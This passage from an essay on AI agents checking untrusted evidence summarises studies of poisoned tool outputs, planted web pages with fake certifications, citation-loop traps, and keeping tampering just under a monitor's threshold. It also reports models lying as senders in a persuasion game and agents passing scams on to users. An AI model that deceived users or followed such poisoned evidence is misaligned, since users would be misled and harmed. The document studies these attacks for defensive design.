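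An operator can do better by fixing the checking rate in code at slightly above a fifth. Sellers then have no reason to lie, so they claim that a device is sound only for the 30% that are, and the agent checks about 6% of all devices. Counting the cost of checks, the agent's average payoff is 0.99, compared with 0.925 when it decides case by case whether to check.

The threat of a penalty doesn't deter anonymous attackers, because they never face one. If all the sellers are anonymous, every seller claims its device is sound, and the agent has to check every claim. It then always decides correctly, but each check lowers its payoff by 0.2, leaving 0.8, which is still more than the 0.7 it would get by never buying. But the agent bears this loss on every check, while an attacker can replace an exposed page with almost no effort.

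### What if someone else does the checking?

Schlichtkrull's experiment gave models the results of checks. It used 60 fictional scenarios, ten each about charity, finance, health care, law, politics and useless products. In each one, a research agent had found a misleading document, such as an advert for a trading scheme that promised returns of 8–12% a month. The agent had to decide whether to pass the information on to its user. The table shows how often 19 models did so:

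| Help the model received | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 88% | 98.3% (three models) |
| A fact-check | 3.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 39% | 76.7% (Command R+) |
| A warning about the source | 0% (three models) | 15% | 50% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Both | 0% (eight models) | 5% | 31.7% (Command R+) |

Without help, 18 of the 19 models passed along all ten charity scams, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had passed along none of the health care documents. Larger models were no better in general, and in several families the smallest model made the best use of the help.

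Schlichtkrull wrote this protective information himself, which consisted of a sentence refuting each document and a critical assessment of its source. The prompts in the paper's appendix show that he labelled these "FACT-CHECK" and "SOURCE WARNING" and told the model that it had found them. The experiment therefore measures whether a model uses a correct check, which is easier than making one.

If a real system found the right fact-check 65% of the time and nothing useful otherwise, the models would have passed on about 56% of the documents on average, instead of 39%. A system that sometimes confirmed false documents could do worse. The experiment included no honest documents, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

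Schlichtkrull also tested whether telling a model to be careful helps. With a generic prompt, Grok 3 relayed 91.7% of the documents. With the instructions that xAI wrote for Grok on X, which include advice not to trust sources blindly, it relayed 65%. Removing that advice raised the figure only to 70%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the instructions.

### Spending a checking budget

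In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had models choose what to check. In their game, MixTalk, a sender knows 12 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. The receiver has tools to check six of them, such as a car's service records, but can't check the others, such as how comfortable the ride is. Some of the tools are unreliable.

The sender chooses which facts to make claims about, may lie, and pays a fee for each claim. The receiver can then make two to four checks, depending on the round, and pays for each before estimating all 12 facts. If a perfectly reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses its entire persuasion reward for that round. A larger version of the game has 24 facts and allows three to eight checks.

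The researchers measured three kinds of distrust, giving more weight to important facts. *Skepticism* is the share of the sender's claims that the receiver rejects. *Paranoia* is the share it rejects even though they are true. *Pessimism* is how far below average the receiver estimates the facts the sender left out.

Five models played both roles, with 90 rounds for each pairing in each version. These are the receivers' results in the smaller version, where the payoff is accuracy minus the cost of checks:

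| Receiver | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Payoff | Skepticism | Paranoia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

All five models were about equally accurate, so their ranking depended on how much they spent on checks. GPT-5 mini came first, even though about two fifths of the claims it rejected were true. GPT-4.1 mini, the only model that doesn't reason before answering, came last because it spent almost four times as much on checks as GPT-5 mini. Its estimates were as good as GPT-5 mini's, although Mahmud and colleagues say it did extremely poorly at strategic reasoning.

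In the larger version, senders left out at least half of the facts by weight. Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini estimated the missing facts at close to their average values, so they barely treated omission as a bad sign. That may have been reasonable, since a sender could have left facts out to avoid the fee.

Kimi was one of the two best senders but a poor receiver, and Gemini was the reverse. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill in one role largely comes at the expense of the other, but five models are too few to show this, and GPT-4.1 mini was weak in both roles. Kimi lied often and was the best sender in the smaller version, but in the larger one receivers caught more of its lies and Grok overtook it.

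The researchers also changed the rules for one pairing, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When claims were free and the receiver couldn't check anything, Grok lied far more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, Grok almost stopped lying and left out unfavorable facts instead. GPT-5 mini's estimates were least accurate under the first rule and most accurate under the second.

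Mahmud and colleagues tried to improve a receiver by writing a playbook from the tournament records. They found the receiver that did best in each round, then worked out how often these winners checked each kind of claim and how much they spent. They gave Grok these figures in its prompt and capped its spending at 1.25 times the winners' average. Grok's payoff rose by 0.8% in the smaller version and 6.5% in the larger one, where its spending on checks fell by 18.7% and its accuracy held steady. The playbook mainly made Grok check less. The test reused the senders' original messages, so no sender could learn the playbook and lie about the facts that a receiver following it would neglect.

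### Checking against the same corrupted data

MixTalk's tools sometimes return wrong results, but the sender can't tamper with them. An agent on the web, though, may check a claim against data the attacker has also corrupted.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) asked agents to analyze small tables. They altered the output of the agents' tools but not the tables. In one task, the tool reported the highest revenue correctly but attached it to the wrong store. Agents running a GPT model in three software frameworks completed 92–99% of 118 tasks with unaltered output and 59–67% with altered output.

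When the researchers altered only the first output, simply trying again helped, because the second attempt could reach the correct data. When they kept altering outputs, agents sometimes adopted the wrong answer even after checking it. The apparent benefit of an instruction to verify may therefore come from the second attempt, so tests of such instructions should compare them with a plain retry.

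The same problem affects financial advice. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) replayed 23-turn conversations with ten clients, in which an agent recommended stocks from a list of ten. They reversed the risk scores in the agent's tool results, so that a speculative stock looked safe. They also adjusted other figures to match, added slanted headlines and inserted a high-risk fund labeled as safe. Seven models recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the client in 65–93% of turns. With clean data, they did so in 46–78% of turns, partly because the list was so short.

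A later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock* (2026), tested eight models and found that the rate with corrupted data was 65–99%. A standard measure of recommendation quality barely changed because it doesn't account for whether a stock suits the client, so a developer relying on it would have missed the problem.

The agents rarely detected the problem themselves. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the reversed scores in about 5 of 230 turns and followed them anyway. Telling agents to verify their own advice didn't work, because they reread the same corrupted data. *Sell Me This Stock* also describes a cross-check against a leading model's existing knowledge of the stocks, which the attacker couldn't alter. The cross-check flagged corrupted data in 99–100% of turns but didn't make the recommendations more suitable overall.

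An independent check is therefore useless if the agent can ignore it. The operator can make the check binding with ordinary code that looks up each stock's risk score in a separate database and removes every stock above the client's limit before the agent ranks the rest.

Using trusted scores only to detect tampering gives weaker protection. Wu and colleagues tested a monitor that compared the tool's scores with trusted ones and allowed differences of one point. It caught the full reversal every time, but an attacker who stayed within the limit still got unsuitable recommendations in 94% of turns. The monitor also couldn't detect slanted headlines, which changed the agent's recommendations even when all the numbers were correct.

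Searching for more pages doesn't guarantee independence either. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2024 check claims that human fact-checkers had already judged. They substituted false passages for some of the ten that a search returned. Of the verdicts the models gave, 8% were wrong with no false passages, 40% with one, 56% with three and 58% with five. With five, the error rate ranged from 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for Qwen2.5 72B.

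False passages written as plain news prose misled the models more often (55%) than those written as formal text full of citations (42%) or as rumor (37%). The models also wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims worded cautiously ("results suggest") but only 6.8% of those worded confidently. Cautious wording made no clear difference to how well they caught false claims.

An attacker can also supply the evidence that a checker looks for. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) describes three levels of planted page. The first asserts the false claim, the second works it into a guide or ranking, and the third adds ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback that seem to confirm it. An agent that checks the claim only against the evidence on a third-level page will find it supported. The agent needs to ask the certifying body, using an address that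 it didn't get from the page.

### What does independent evidence cost?

*Sell Me This Stock* concludes that safe use needs a data source "the agent cannot influence". For protection against planted facts, the source must also be one that the attacker can't influence. Suppose the agent's belief is 0.5 and it consults a source that is perfect except that the attacker has corrupted it with probability s. A corrupted source confirms a defective device, so

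value of the check = 0.5 × (1 − s)

The check is worth 0.1 if s is 0.8 and 0.5 if s is zero. The agent should therefore be willing to pay up to five times as much for a source that the attacker can't influence. A source becomes a more attractive target as more agents rely on it, so s may rise over time.

Strong models usually rely on trustworthy evidence when they have it. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence that the user had approved, mixed with manipulative material such as fabricated endorsements and false urgency. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the option that the approved evidence supported 88% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 84% of the time. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters did so 52–59% of the time, and 66–80% after training. Some of the remaining errors were ordinary mistakes in reasoning about genuine evidence.

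Getting that evidence takes money and time, and an attacker can increase both. Zhan and colleagues planted fake academic papers that cited each other in loops. GPT-4o followed citations into these traps in 95% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%, and agents that entered typically wasted about half of their steps there. Limiting the number of steps caps the waste, but the agent may then run out of steps before checking anything useful.

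An operator can reduce the cost of checking by sharing results between users. A £5 check is expensive for someone buying a cable, but if 10,000 users ask about the same cable, it costs each of them a twentieth of a penny. However, a wrong result then reaches all 10,000. Schlichtkrull suggests a similar saving from consulting databases of published fact-checks, because misleading claims often recur. These databases won't cover a newly invented ingredient.

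Independent sources also leave out honest newcomers. Suppose a trustworthy register lists 80% of sound devices and no defective ones, and the agent buys only what is listed. The agent is then right 94% of the time, and its only mistakes are rejecting sound devices. If the register lists only half of the sound devices, as it might for a new kind of product, the agent is right 85% of the time.

Some decisions can't wait for independent evidence. Donations to disaster relief usually peak right after a disaster, before anyone has had time to investigate new charities. Nearly every model in Schlichtkrull's experiment fell for all the fake charities when it had no help. An agent could avoid most of these by giving only to charities that were on an official register before the disaster, but it would also turn away genuine new ones.
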